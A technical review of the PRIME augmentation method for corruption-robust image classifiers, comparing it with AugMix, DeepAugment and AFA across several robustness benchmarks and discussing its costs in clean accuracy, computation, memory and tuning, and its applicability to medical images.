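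On ImageNet-C, PRIME still compares well with newer training methods for ResNet-50. *Suppress and Diversify*, which cites PRIME but doesn't test it, keeps the first-layer filters whose responses change least when an image is corrupted and replaces the others with flipped or shuffled copies of those it keeps. For a ResNet-50 with a modern training recipe of 600 epochs and several kinds of augmentation, this lowers the mCE from 66.5 to 61.5. PRIME's original network has an mCE of 57.5.

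Newer network designs can reach similar robustness without augmentation aimed specifically at corruptions. Yang and colleagues report an mCE of 56.2 for ConvNeXt-small and 53.6 for ConvNeXt-base, the latter equal to that of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix. Adding their method to ConvNeXt-base lowers the mCE to 50.7, slightly better than the 51.3 of a ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and PRIME. They did not train a ConvNeXt with PRIME, so it is unclear how much PRIME would help a network that is already this robust.

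*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares a network trained with PRIME to others trained with NoisyMix and PixMix, which blends training pictures with fractals and other patterns. The comparison covers how well the networks detect unfamiliar kinds of images, not how accurately they classify corrupted ones. A direct test on ImageNet-C would require training the same network with each method for the same number of passes through the training data.

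## Whether the gains carry over to other kinds of corruption

Networks trained with PRIME may score well on ImageNet-C because they handle corrupted images in general, or only because their training images resemble the corrupted images in the benchmark. The resemblance is close, as measured by SimCLRv2 distances. Tests on other kinds of corruption help distinguish these explanations.

### Why resemblance matters

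Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) argue in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* that an augmentation helps against a corruption to the extent that some of the images it produces look like that corruption. The benchmark's rule against training on the test corruptions doesn't exclude augmentations that resemble them. In their first experiment, they trained several CIFAR-10 networks, each on one type of transformation, and tested them on motion blur. Color changes didn't help, but shifts, rotations and shears reduced the error considerably, because overlaid copies of a shifted picture look blurred.

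To measure resemblance, they describe each transformation *t* by the average change it causes in a trained network's features φ:

$$f(t) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\varphi(t(x)) - \varphi(x)\big].$$

The *minimal sample distance* between an augmentation and a corruption is then

$$d = \min_{a \in A}\big\|f(a) - \mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|,$$

where *A* is a set of 100,000 random samples from the augmentation and the expectation averages over samples of the corruption. Suppose there is only one feature, which the corruption raises by 10 on average, and that the augmentation has three equally common outputs, which change it by −10, 0 and 9. The average output is 10.3 away from the corruption, but the closest is only 1 away, so the minimal sample distance is 1.

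They use the closest sample because a few similar training images seem to be enough to make a network robust to a corruption. When they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, the error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images contained that noise.

Mintun and colleagues then trained a network on each of the 512 possible combinations of nine of AugMix's operations. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6. It reached 0.90 for impulse noise but was only 0.27 for brightness, 0.33 for JPEG compression and 0.35 for pixelation.

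This correlation may be confounded, because adding operations to a list can only bring the closest sample nearer, and a longer list might also help for some other reason. In a further experiment, Mintun and colleagues avoided this problem by fixing the number of transformations. They drew 100,000 transformations from AugMix and trained networks only on those closest to the test corruptions or only on those farthest from them. About 100 of the closest were enough to beat ordinary AugMix, by around one point at best. Training on the farthest lowered accuracy by around five points.

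### How Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar

If resemblance explains much of the improvement on ImageNet-C, the improvement should shrink on corruptions that look different. Mintun and colleagues built ImageNet-C-bar to test this:

1. They adapted 30 new corruptions from common image filters and types of noise, with ten severities each.
2. They assembled 100,000 candidate test sets of ten corruptions at five severities. An ordinary network's average error on each set had to be within one percentage point of its error on ImageNet-C.
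3. For every corruption in a candidate set, they measured the distance to the nearest ImageNet-C corruption, and averaged the results.
4. They ranked the 30 corruptions by how much each contributed to this distance and kept the top ten.

The second step keeps the new set from being harder overall. They also fixed the procedure before looking at how any augmentation method performed.

Every augmentation method tested helped less on ImageNet-C-bar than on ImageNet-C. Patch Gaussian, which adds noise to a square patch of each image, lowered a ResNet-50's error by 8.8 points on ImageNet-C but by only 1.1 on ImageNet-C-bar. AugMix's improvement fell from 8.9 to 5.3 points and DeepAugment's from 11.5 to 6.7. By contrast, of five other networks that owe their robustness mainly to their design or to extra data, three did better on ImageNet-C-bar and the other two were at most 1.1 points worse.

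The choice of ten corruptions still affects the results. Mintun and colleagues acknowledge that one of them, blue noise sample, which scatters dark pixels over the picture, is conceptually close to impulse noise. Excluding it and the checkerboard corruption would shrink AugMix's improvement further, to 3.1 points.

### PRIME on ImageNet-C-bar

Modas and colleagues tested the same ResNet-50 networks on this set. The table gives accuracy in percent.

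| Corruption | Standard | AugMix | DeepAugment | PRIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue noise sample | 36.2 | 59.5 | 60.1 | 59.5 |
| Single-frequency noise | 19.0 | 36.2 | 45.6 | 41.9 |
| Concentric sine waves | 14.4 | 25.6 | 25.4 | 26.9 |
| Plasma noise | 24.3 | 23.1 | 26.5 | 36.4 |
| Inverse sparkles | 20.9 | 21.6 | 24.4 | 28.3 |
| Caustic refraction (as through rippling water) | 54.1 | 59.1 | 57.7 | 60.1 |
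| Perlin noise | 61.6 | 65.3 | 68.4 | 66.5 |
| Brown noise | 57.8 | 56.5 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| Checkerboard | 46.1 | 51.7 | 46.8 | 48.1 |
| Sparkles | 65.2 | 66.4 | 66.8 | 66.5 |
| **ImageNet-C-bar average** | 40.0 | 46.5 | 48.3 | 49.6 |
| **ImageNet-C average** | 39.2 | 48.3 | 52.6 | 55.0 |

PRIME still has the highest average, but its lead over AugMix falls from 6.7 points on ImageNet-C to 3.1, its lead over DeepAugment from 2.4 to 1.3, and its gain over standard training from 15.8 to 9.6.

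Modas and colleagues conclude that PRIME's gains carry over to other corrupted datasets. About 60% of the gain carries over, but it varies widely between corruptions. Almost half of the carried-over gain comes from blue noise sample and single-frequency noise, where PRIME gains about 23 points each. On sparkles, checkerboard, brown noise and Perlin noise, it gains between 1 and 5 points.

PRIME's lead over DeepAugment comes mostly from plasma noise, where PRIME is 9.9 points ahead. On the other nine corruptions, PRIME leads by only 0.3 points on average. Without plasma noise, its lead over AugMix would be 1.9 points.

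On ImageNet-100, the ranking is the same and PRIME's leads shrink even more, from 10.9 to 4.0 points over AugMix and from 3.9 to 1.2 over DeepAugment. PRIME also lowers accuracy there on two corruptions, from 66.4% to 59.2% on the checkerboard and from 78.4% to 75.5% on sparkles. The checkerboard hides parts of the picture, which none of PRIME's primitives is designed to do. Mintun and colleagues similarly suggest that AutoAugment did well on this corruption because its geometric operations leave empty areas.

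### Other tests

Vaish and colleagues ran a wider set of tests on the networks they had trained from scratch. One test, 3D common corruptions, accounts for the scene's geometry, so that fog, for example, thickens with distance. Another, ImageNet-R, contains paintings, embroidery and other artistic renditions of ImageNet objects. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-50. Both AugMix networks use the JSD loss.

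| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C-bar | 3D common corruptions | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 39.2 | 39.9 | 41.2 | 36.2 |
| AugMix | 43.4 | 44.6 | 41.9 | 33.0 |
| PRIME | 49.2 | 46.4 | 47.2 | 38.5 |
| AFA | 46.2 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 38.1 |
| AugMix and AFA | 50.6 | 51.8 | 47.6 | 36.3 |
| PRIME and AFA | 53.9 | 54.2 | 50.2 | 40.9 |

PRIME's gain on ImageNet-C-bar is only 6.5 points in this setup, 1.8 points more than AugMix's. With the compact transformer CCT, the gain is 4.2 points on ImageNet-C-bar, compared with 10.2 on ImageNet-C. The ten-point gain that Modas and colleagues report is therefore at the high end.

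PRIME does better on 3D common corruptions, gaining 6.0 points with ResNet-50 and more than 7 with ResNet-18 and CCT, while AugMix gains less than one point with ResNet-50. The 3D test may be closer to ImageNet-C than ImageNet-C-bar is, because it contains more realistic versions of familiar corruptions such as fog, blur and sensor noise.

PRIME also makes predictions steadier. ImageNet-P contains short image sequences that change slightly from frame to frame, and its score measures how often the predicted class changes, relative to AlexNet. PRIME lowers this score from 58.0% to 45.4% for ResNet-50, and adding AFA lowers it to 40.4%.

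Artistic images test robustness to changes in style rather than to damage. On ImageNet-R, Modas and colleagues report an accuracy of 42.2% for both PRIME and DeepAugment, 41.0% for AugMix and 36.2% for standard training. PRIME's gain over standard training is 6 points in these results, but only 2.3 points in experiments by Vaish and colleagues. Modas and colleagues also tested on stylized ImageNet, which contains photographs redrawn in the style of paintings. PRIME raises accuracy there from 7.4% to 14.0%, about the same as DeepAugment's 14.2%, but the network still misclassifies about six out of seven pictures.

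None of these tests uses naturally damaged photographs. Mintun and colleagues note that two earlier studies disagreed about whether improvements on synthetic corruptions carry over to real ones. They suggest the answer depends on how closely each study's synthetic corruptions resembled the real ones.

### How much of AFA's gain comes from overlap

Adding AFA to PRIME raises accuracy on ImageNet-C-bar from 46.4% to 54.2%, a gain of 7.8 points, compared with 4.7 points on ImageNet-C. AFA alone is also more accurate than PRIME on ImageNet-C-bar, though less accurate on ImageNet-C.

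But AFA has an advantage here, because two of the ten corruptions closely resemble the gratings it adds to images in training. Single-frequency noise is a grating, and concentric sine waves are a circular version of one. Vaish and colleagues report some of the largest improvements on both, as well as on plasma noise and several kinds of pixel noise. They show results for individual corruptions only in charts, but the averages allow a rough estimate.

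An average gain of 7.8 points over ten corruptions totals 78 points. If the eight corruptions without sine waves gained 4.7 points each, the average gain on ImageNet-C, they would account for about 38 points. The two with sine waves would account for the other 40, or about 20 points each. Overlap would then explain about 3 of the 7.8 points, leaving a gain equal to that on ImageNet-C.

Overlap is very unlikely to explain the whole gain. Given the accuracies that Modas and colleagues measured for PRIME, the network would need to average about 73% on the two sine-wave corruptions for overlap to explain it all, and its clean accuracy is only 74.5%. AFA also adds 3.0 points to PRIME on 3D common corruptions and 2.4 on ImageNet-R, where there is no obvious overlap, although the doubled computation may contribute.

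### Resemblance or regularization

These methods might also work by *regularizing* the network, or keeping it from fitting the training pictures too closely. A regularized network might cope better with any kind of change, even one that looks nothing like its training pictures.

Vaish and colleagues offer some evidence for this. They measured the size of the weights in each convolutional layer of their ResNet-50 networks and found that PRIME and AFA both make the weights smaller. AugMix does not, although it also improves robustness. Adding AFA to PRIME doesn't shrink the weights further, yet it raises accuracy on both benchmarks. Smaller weights therefore can't be the whole explanation. Weight size is also hard to interpret in a ResNet, where batch normalization follows each convolution. Halving all the weights in a layer halves its output, and the normalization then cancels the change.

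Yoo and Yoon (2025) propose a more general account in *A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness*. A solution, meaning the weights found by training, is *flat* if small changes to it hardly raise the loss. Yoo and Yoon argue that augmentation leads to flatter solutions because a small change to the weights has the same effect as a small change to each picture.

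In the simplest case, a network has one weight *w* and one input pixel *x*, and it outputs *wx*. With *w* = 2 and *x* = 0.5, the output is 1. Either raising the weight to 2.4 or brightening the pixel to 0.6 changes the output to 1.2. A network that correctly classifies all slightly altered pictures should therefore also classify correctly when its weights change slightly. For deep networks, Yoo and Yoon rely on a linear approximation.

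From this they derive a bound on the error under new conditions:

$$\text{test error} < \text{training error} + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{Div}(D,T) + \text{complexity term}.$$

The training error is the error on the augmented pictures. The complexity term shrinks as the augmentation covers a larger neighborhood around each original. Augmentation doesn't change Div(*D*,*T*), which is twice the largest difference between the probabilities that the original and test distributions assign to the same set of pictures. If one can reliably tell clean pictures from noisy ones, half of Div is close to 1, so the bound allows an error rate of 100%.

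The theory also assumes that every slightly altered version of a picture can occur in training. AFA can't produce most of these versions, because only nine random numbers determine the gratings in each picture, while a 224×224 color picture has about 150,000 values.

Yoo and Yoon did not test PRIME or AFA. They measured how often several other methods produce pictures very close to the original, and found that methods that never do so tend not to help. On CIFAR, DeepAugment almost never does, and it raised the corruption error. But how often a method produces such pictures doesn't predict how much it helps. On ImageNet, 1.13% of AugMix's outputs and 1.10% of DeepAugment's were within the same distance of the original, yet AugMix lowered the ImageNet-C error of a ResNet-18 by 0.03 points and DeepAugment by 12.7. On CIFAR-10, PixMix produced far fewer nearby pictures than AugMix and improved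 robustness more.

Resemblance explains the uneven gains better than a general effect does. A general effect would not obviously raise accuracy by 23 points on blue noise sample and by one on sparkles, or lower it on checkerboard. But resemblance probably isn't the only cause, because even the least similar transformations provided much of the benefit. Accuracy with the farthest AugMix transformations was about five points lower than with AugMix, whereas ordinary training is about 14 points worse than AugMix without the JSD loss. PRIME's modest gains on ImageNet-R also suggest some broader effect.

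*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) reviews other proposed explanations, including networks' preference for texture over shape and the thickness of the boundaries between classes. It also cites a large-scale evaluation by Gavrikov and Keuper (2024), who found that several assumptions about such preferences do not hold for robustness.

### Benchmarks for models trained on web-scale data

Li and colleagues compared the features of LAION, a large web collection used as training data, with those of ImageNet-C and their own benchmark, LAION-C. On a standard measure of distance between image collections, LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from LAION-C.

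LAION-C has 16 broad classes and six distortions at five intensities. Some distortions rebuild the picture from small tiles or bent vertical strips, and others cover it with stickers or geometric shapes. Across 58 models, average accuracy on a 16-class version of ImageNet-C stayed near or above 60% even at high intensities, while accuracy on LAION-C fell much more sharply.

Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a large vision transformer on the LAION-C distortions to check that the pictures still contained enough information. The table shows its accuracy in percent.

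| Distortion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 |
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 |

The average rose from 57% to 88%, so exposure to the exact distortion can greatly improve even a model with web-scale training. These results date from mid-2025 and include no general-purpose models newer than GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, so they probably understate what the best current models can do.

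ImageNet-C remains widely used. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) calls it a standard benchmark, and Siedel and colleagues test on both the original corruptions and the C-bar versions for smaller images. It also reveals weaknesses in some web-trained models. *SwordBench* (2026) tested CLIP, which was trained on web images and captions, and found that Gaussian noise visibly lowered its accuracy from the third severity level and shot noise from the fourth. Web images contain plenty of mild noise, but heavy noise is probably rare.

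Newer benchmarks test how well models answer questions about corrupted images. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites one with 14 types of corruption, on which models' ordinary accuracy was only weakly related to their robustness.

All the PRIME results above come from networks trained on ImageNet or its 100-class subset. Modas and colleagues left combining PRIME with larger datasets to future work, and the AFA and PushPull studies did not test it. A direct test would be to fine-tune a web-trained model with and without PRIME and compare the two versions on LAION-C. If resemblance between augmentations and corruptions matters as much as Mintun and colleagues found, PRIME should help little against stickers and geometric shapes, because they cover parts of the picture as the checkerboard does.

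## What PRIME costs in clean accuracy, computation and tuning

PRIME can raise or lower a network's accuracy on clean photographs, depending on the training method. Modas and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on PRIME images and got 77.0% clean accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 76.1% for standard training. Vaish and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch and got 72.1% with PRIME and 75.6% without.

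### Clean accuracy

The table gives clean accuracy in percent. CCT is the compact transformer from the AFA experiments.

| Study | Dataset and network | JSD loss with PRIME | Standard | PRIME | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modas and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-50, fine-tuned | no | 76.1 | 77.0 | +0.9 |
| | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | no | 88.0 | 87.1 | −0.9 |
| | ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | yes | 88.0 | 85.9 | −2.1 |
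| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | yes | 95.0 | 94.2 | −0.8 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | yes | 76.7 | 78.4 | +1.7 |
| Vaish and colleagues | ImageNet, ResNet-18 | no | 68.9 | 66.0 | −2.9 |
| | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | no | 75.6 | 72.1 | −3.5 |
| | ImageNet, CCT | no | 76.4 | 73.6 | −2.8 |
| | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | no | 94.2 | 94.4 | +0.2 |
| | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | no | 78.3 | 75.5 | −2.8 |

The gain after fine-tuning is weak evidence that PRIME improves clean accuracy, because the fine-tuned network trained for longer. It completed a full ordinary training before it saw any PRIME images, while the standard network had only the ordinary training. Fine-tuning a second network on ordinary photographs for the same number of passes would show how much of the 0.9-point gain comes from the longer training. Vaish and colleagues trained networks with and without PRIME for 90 passes each, which is a fairer test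 of the augmentation, and PRIME lowered clean accuracy by about three points with all three architectures.

Fine-tuning still looks like the better way to use PRIME. The fine-tuned network is also more accurate on corrupted images, at 55.0% against 49.2% for the network trained from scratch. Its learning rate never exceeded 0.01, a twentieth of the maximum that Modas and colleagues used on the smaller datasets. The low rate may have helped the network keep what it had learned from clean images.

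Training ResNet-50 from scratch with PRIME also lowers its accuracy on ImageNet-v2, a newer collection of photographs in the same classes. Accuracy falls from 70.8% to 67.8%, about as much as on the original test set.

Other augmentation methods differ widely in their effect on clean accuracy. In the same experiments by Vaish and colleagues, a ResNet-50 reached 75.9% with TrivialAugment and 74.7% with AugMix and the JSD loss. Yoo and Yoon report that, for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, AugMix lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 points, PixMix by 2.6 and DeepAugment by 4.4. PRIME's 2.9-point drop with a ResNet-18 is therefore fairly typical of the stronger methods. On CIFAR-10, Yoo and Yoon found that AugMix and PixMix raised clean accuracy by more than five points, but their baseline was only 90.3%, several points below the baselines in the table above, which left more room for augmentation to help.

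Adding AFA to PRIME recovers much of the clean accuracy that PRIME loses on ImageNet. ResNet-50 rises from 72.1% to 74.5%, and CCT from 73.6% to 76.6%, slightly above its accuracy with standard training. ResNet-18 regains 1.2 of the 2.9 points it lost. AFA's extra computation may explain some of this recovery. On Tiny ImageNet, however, AFA lowers PRIME's clean accuracy from 63.1% to 62.5%, and on CIFAR-100 it makes almost no difference with CCT.

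### How many corrupted pictures make up for the loss

Siedel and colleagues argue that clean accuracy deserves attention because nobody can be certain how often corruptions occur in the real world. A simple calculation shows how common they would have to be. If a method loses *L* points on clean pictures and gains *G* points on corrupted ones, it improves overall accuracy when the corrupted share of pictures exceeds

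$$p = \frac{L}{L+G}.$$

For the ResNet-50 trained from scratch, PRIME lowers accuracy on clean images by 3.5 points (*L*) and raises it on corrupted images by 10.0 (*G*), so it improves overall accuracy if more than 26% of the images are corrupted. With AFA added, clean accuracy falls by 1.1 points and corrupted accuracy rises by 14.7, which lowers the threshold to 7%. On ImageNet-100 without the JSD loss, the threshold is about 5%.

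These thresholds assume the benchmark's even mix of mild and severe corruptions. PRIME gains less when most of the damage is mild, so the threshold rises. On ImageNet-100 with the JSD loss, it is 9% for the full range of severities but 20% if all corruptions are at the mildest level. Training from scratch with PRIME could therefore reduce overall accuracy on a collection of mostly good photographs. Images from a camera that often works in fog or poor light would easily exceed the threshold.

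### What the JSD loss adds

PRIME works with or without the JSD loss, which rewards similar predictions for different versions of the same picture. The table shows PRIME's accuracy in percent without and with this loss. The ImageNet network with the loss comes from the code repository of Modas and colleagues, and the Tiny ImageNet results come from Vaish and colleagues.

| Dataset | Clean | Corrupted |
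|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-100, ResNet-18 | 87.1 → 85.9 | 68.8 → 71.6 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 77.0 → 75.3 | 55.0 → 56.4 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 63.1 → 63.2 | 39.7 → 41.2 |

Corruption accuracy rises in all three cases, by 1.4 to 2.8 points, but on the full ImageNet, clean accuracy falls by more than corruption accuracy rises. By the formula above, adding the loss there helps only if more than 55% of the images are corrupted, compared with 30% on ImageNet-100.

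On ImageNet-100, most of the benefit is on blur. Averaging the detailed results by group gives these accuracies for PRIME:

| | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without JSD loss | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 |
| With JSD loss | 80.2 | 64.5 | 67.0 | 76.7 |

Blur accounts for about 60% of the total gain from the JSD loss. PRIME's own transformations help least on blur, so the loss partly makes up for their weakness there. In the comparison on the full ImageNet, AugMix used the JSD loss but PRIME did not, so some of AugMix's advantage on blur may come from the loss.

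The JSD loss may improve clean accuracy on small datasets. On CIFAR-100, Modas and colleagues report 78.4% with the loss, and Vaish and colleagues report 75.5% without it. A weaker setup is unlikely to explain the lower figure, because both groups used the same network, number of passes, batch size and weight decay, and Vaish and colleagues' standard network did better than that of Modas and colleagues. The loss may help more on CIFAR-100 than on ImageNet because it discourages overfitting and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class. However, the evidence is only one figure from each of two studies, and the code repository lists 77.6% rather than 78.4%.

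### Making the transformations weaker or stronger

Modas and colleagues tested how PRIME's strength affects both kinds of accuracy. They multiplied the strength σ of every transformation by a common factor α and trained a new ResNet-18 for each value of α. They tried 100 values between 0.001 and 100 for CIFAR-10 and 20 values between 0.01 and 100 for ImageNet-100, evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. To save time, they trained each network for only 30 passes and left out the JSD loss.

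Corruption accuracy was highest at α ≈ 0.2 on CIFAR-10 and α ≈ 1 on ImageNet-100. Below these values, stronger transformations raised corruption accuracy but lowered clean accuracy. Above them, both declined slightly. Someone who cares more about clean accuracy can therefore choose a value below the peak, but there is no reason to go above it.

Modas and colleagues chose the strengths at α = 1 by looking at pictures. These strengths were about right for ImageNet-100 but five times too high for CIFAR-10. At the best setting for CIFAR-10, the maximum σ for filters is 0.8 instead of 4. Plain mid-gray areas then stay between black and white in about 65% of filter draws, compared with 24% at the published strength. The color maps shift colors by only about one gray level out of 255, so the filters probably account for most of the effect at this setting.

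The factor of five may partly reflect the short training. Networks often need more passes to benefit from strong augmentation, so the best α after 100 passes could be higher than after 30. Because the experiment scales all three primitives together, it can't show whether the filters alone were too strong, or whether stronger color maps and weaker filters would do better still.

Setting the strength α too high does little harm. Performance falls only slightly above the peak, even though the values tested went up to 100. At that setting, nearly every filter turns plain areas completely black or white. Training probably still works because blending mixes back in a quarter of the original picture on average. If so, a recognizable final blend is enough, and Modas and colleagues' requirement that every transformed picture stay recognizable is stricter than necessary.

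They located both peaks using the benchmark's test corruptions. This is fine for studying the trade-off, but anyone who picks α this way and then reports the score on the same corruptions will overstate the network's robustness. Using the four extra corruptions that Hendrycks and Dietterich set aside for tuning avoids this problem.

### Training time and memory

On ImageNet-100, Modas and colleagues found that training with PRIME took 1.27 times as long as standard training, while training with AugMix took 1.20 times as long. PRIME therefore took about 6% longer than AugMix.

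These figures probably leave out the JSD loss, which roughly triples the network's computation. The 1.27 therefore applies to PRIME without that loss, which scores 68.8% on ImageNet-100. Reaching 71.6% with the loss takes considerably more computation. Training with the JSD loss for 1.5 times as many passes raises corruption accuracy further, to 72.5%, and clean accuracy slightly, from 85.9% to 86.1%. Modas and colleagues credit the diversity of PRIME's images for this improvement, but they did not give AugMix or DeepAugment the same extra training.

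Memory is a bigger obstacle than time. According to Vaish and colleagues, PRIME needs 2.5 times the memory of standard training, although the network's own computation stays the same. Based on their other figures, the extra memory seems to come from generating the images. Adding PRIME to AFA takes another 1.44 times the memory of standard training, close to the 1.50 that PRIME adds on its own. Adding AugMix without the JSD loss takes only another 0.21.

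The color maps are probably the cause, since their sine waves take up about 3 gigabytes per batch. If memory use grew in proportion to batch size, a graphics card that can hold at most 256 pictures in standard training could hold about 100 with PRIME. Generating the pictures in smaller groups, or on the computer's main processor, should reduce peak memory use but might take longer.

Those who only need a robust network don't have to train one. In December 2021, Modas and colleagues released their trained networks for all four datasets, including ImageNet networks trained with both DeepAugment and PRIME. The download is about 340 megabytes.

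### Preparing the pictures in advance

PRIME normally creates new pictures throughout training. Modas and colleagues also tried creating them once, before training, and storing them:

1. Make *k* PRIME versions of every training photograph, with *k* between 1 and 10.
2. Add them to the originals, so that the training set becomes *k* + 1 times as large.
3. Divide the number of passes by *k* + 1, so that the network gets the same number of updates as before.

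They trained ResNet-18 networks without the JSD loss. The table gives corruption accuracy in percent.

| PRIME pictures | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| One stored version per photograph | – | 65 |
| Four stored versions | 88.8 | 67.2 |
| New versions throughout training | 89.3 | 68.8 |

With four stored versions of each photograph, the network trains for 20 passes and sees each version 20 times, whereas with new versions it sees about 100 different ones. Four stored versions still provide 92% of the gain over standard training on ImageNet-100, and a single one provides 80%. Accuracy improves only very slowly beyond four.

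A network therefore doesn't need to see many versions of the same photograph. With one version of each, the training set still contains over 100,000 different random transformations, and the network can apparently apply what it learns from one photograph to others. This fits Mintun and colleagues' finding that about 100 well-chosen transformations were enough to match AugMix.

Clean accuracy on ImageNet-100 hardly depended on the number of stored versions. It stayed around 87%, a percentage point below standard training, even with *k* = 1, when half of the training pictures are unaltered. So mixing in more clean pictures doesn't seem to restore clean accuracy.

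Making four versions of each image instead of 100 eliminates 96% of the augmentation work, which would reduce the extra training time from 27% to about 1%. But the training set then takes up five times the disk space, and possibly more because speckled pictures compress poorly. Saving them as JPEG files would add compression artifacts and remove some of the speckle.

DeepAugment always uses stored pictures. Modas and colleagues did not measure its running time. They count training its two image networks as part of the computation it requires, but anyone who uses existing networks only needs to convert the dataset once. With two stored versions per photograph, DeepAugment reaches 67.7% on ImageNet-100-C, about the same as PRIME with four. When both methods store their pictures, PRIME's advantage is therefore mainly convenience. To be more accurate than DeepAugment, PRIME needs new pictures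 throughout training.

### Tuning for other image sizes

PRIME has at least nine settings: a filter size, cutoffs for the warps and color maps, maximum strengths for the filters and color maps, the number of color frequencies used at a time, the numbers of chains and slots, and the distribution of the mixing weights. By comparison, AFA has one main setting, the mean strength of its gratings, which has little effect on its results.

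Modas and colleagues note that PRIME's parameter values may have to change with image size, and they publish values only for CIFAR and ImageNet. An object that fills the image covers 49 times as many pixels at 224×224 as at 32×32. Heavy speckle can hide the object in the smaller image but leaves it recognizable in the larger one, because the eye averages over many pixels. This plausibly explains why the ImageNet color maps can be so much stronger and finer than the CIFAR ones.

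Larger pictures have the opposite problem, because a 3×3 filter on a 512×512 picture affects only very fine detail. To cover the same fraction of the picture as on ImageNet, the filter would have to be about 7×7, and at that size slight changes in strength might destroy the content. If that happens often, the network learns to assign labels to pictures that no longer show the object.

The factor α makes the method easier to adapt, since only one number has to be tuned for the strengths. The 20 short runs on ImageNet-100 took 600 passes through the data, as many as six full training runs, and a coarser search would need fewer. Tuning α does not adjust the filter size, the cutoffs or the mixing, and the mixing can matter a great deal, as it did in Modas's experiments with cups and glasses.

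### Medical images

Modas and colleagues call PRIME "a ready-to-use recipe for data-scarce domains such as medical imaging", but their experiments include no medical images, and nobody seems to have published a test of PRIME on such images since. The MRI study by Vaish and colleagues covered AFA and MixUp but not PRIME.

Research on other augmentation methods suggests that PRIME's published settings may not transfer to medical images. Pattilachan, Demir and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Appraisal of Data Augmentation Methods for Imaging-Based Medical Diagnosis Applications*, found that common changes to brightness and contrast distorted MRI scans, removed texture and made classification worse. They conclude that such methods need manual adjustment for medical images. *MediAug* (2025) warns that methods designed for photographs can distort the features that reveal a disease.

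PRIME's color shifts leave a dog in a photograph recognizable, but small differences in brightness can determine the diagnosis in a medical image. At full strength, the typical shift is 40 gray levels. On a CT scan displayed over a range of 400 Hounsfield units (a measure of X-ray density), that corresponds to about 63 units, slightly more than the difference between water and muscle. Blending reduces the shift to about 16 units on average, which could still hide a faint lesion.

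Some researchers have built the adjustment into the method. *MedAugment* (2023) reports that posterizing quickly ruins medical images, so its designers set the strengths of such operations through extensive preliminary experiments. The user picks one of five levels, which controls how strong the operations are and how often they occur. PRIME could use α similarly, but someone would first have to find suitable starting values for each type of image.

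The ranking of augmentation methods may also change. Gong's bachelor's thesis, *A Comparative Evaluation of Accuracy-Robustness Trade-offs in Modern Image Data Augmentation Methods* (2026), compared several methods on CIFAR and on small pictures of skin lesions and tissue samples, using a ResNet-18 and a vision transformer. The benefits varied with the type of image and the network, and methods with similar clean accuracy could differ considerably on corrupted pictures. Gong recommends testing augmentation on the intended kind of image. For PRIME, that test should include clean accuracy, since a loss of three points may matter more in a diagnosis than in sorting photographs.
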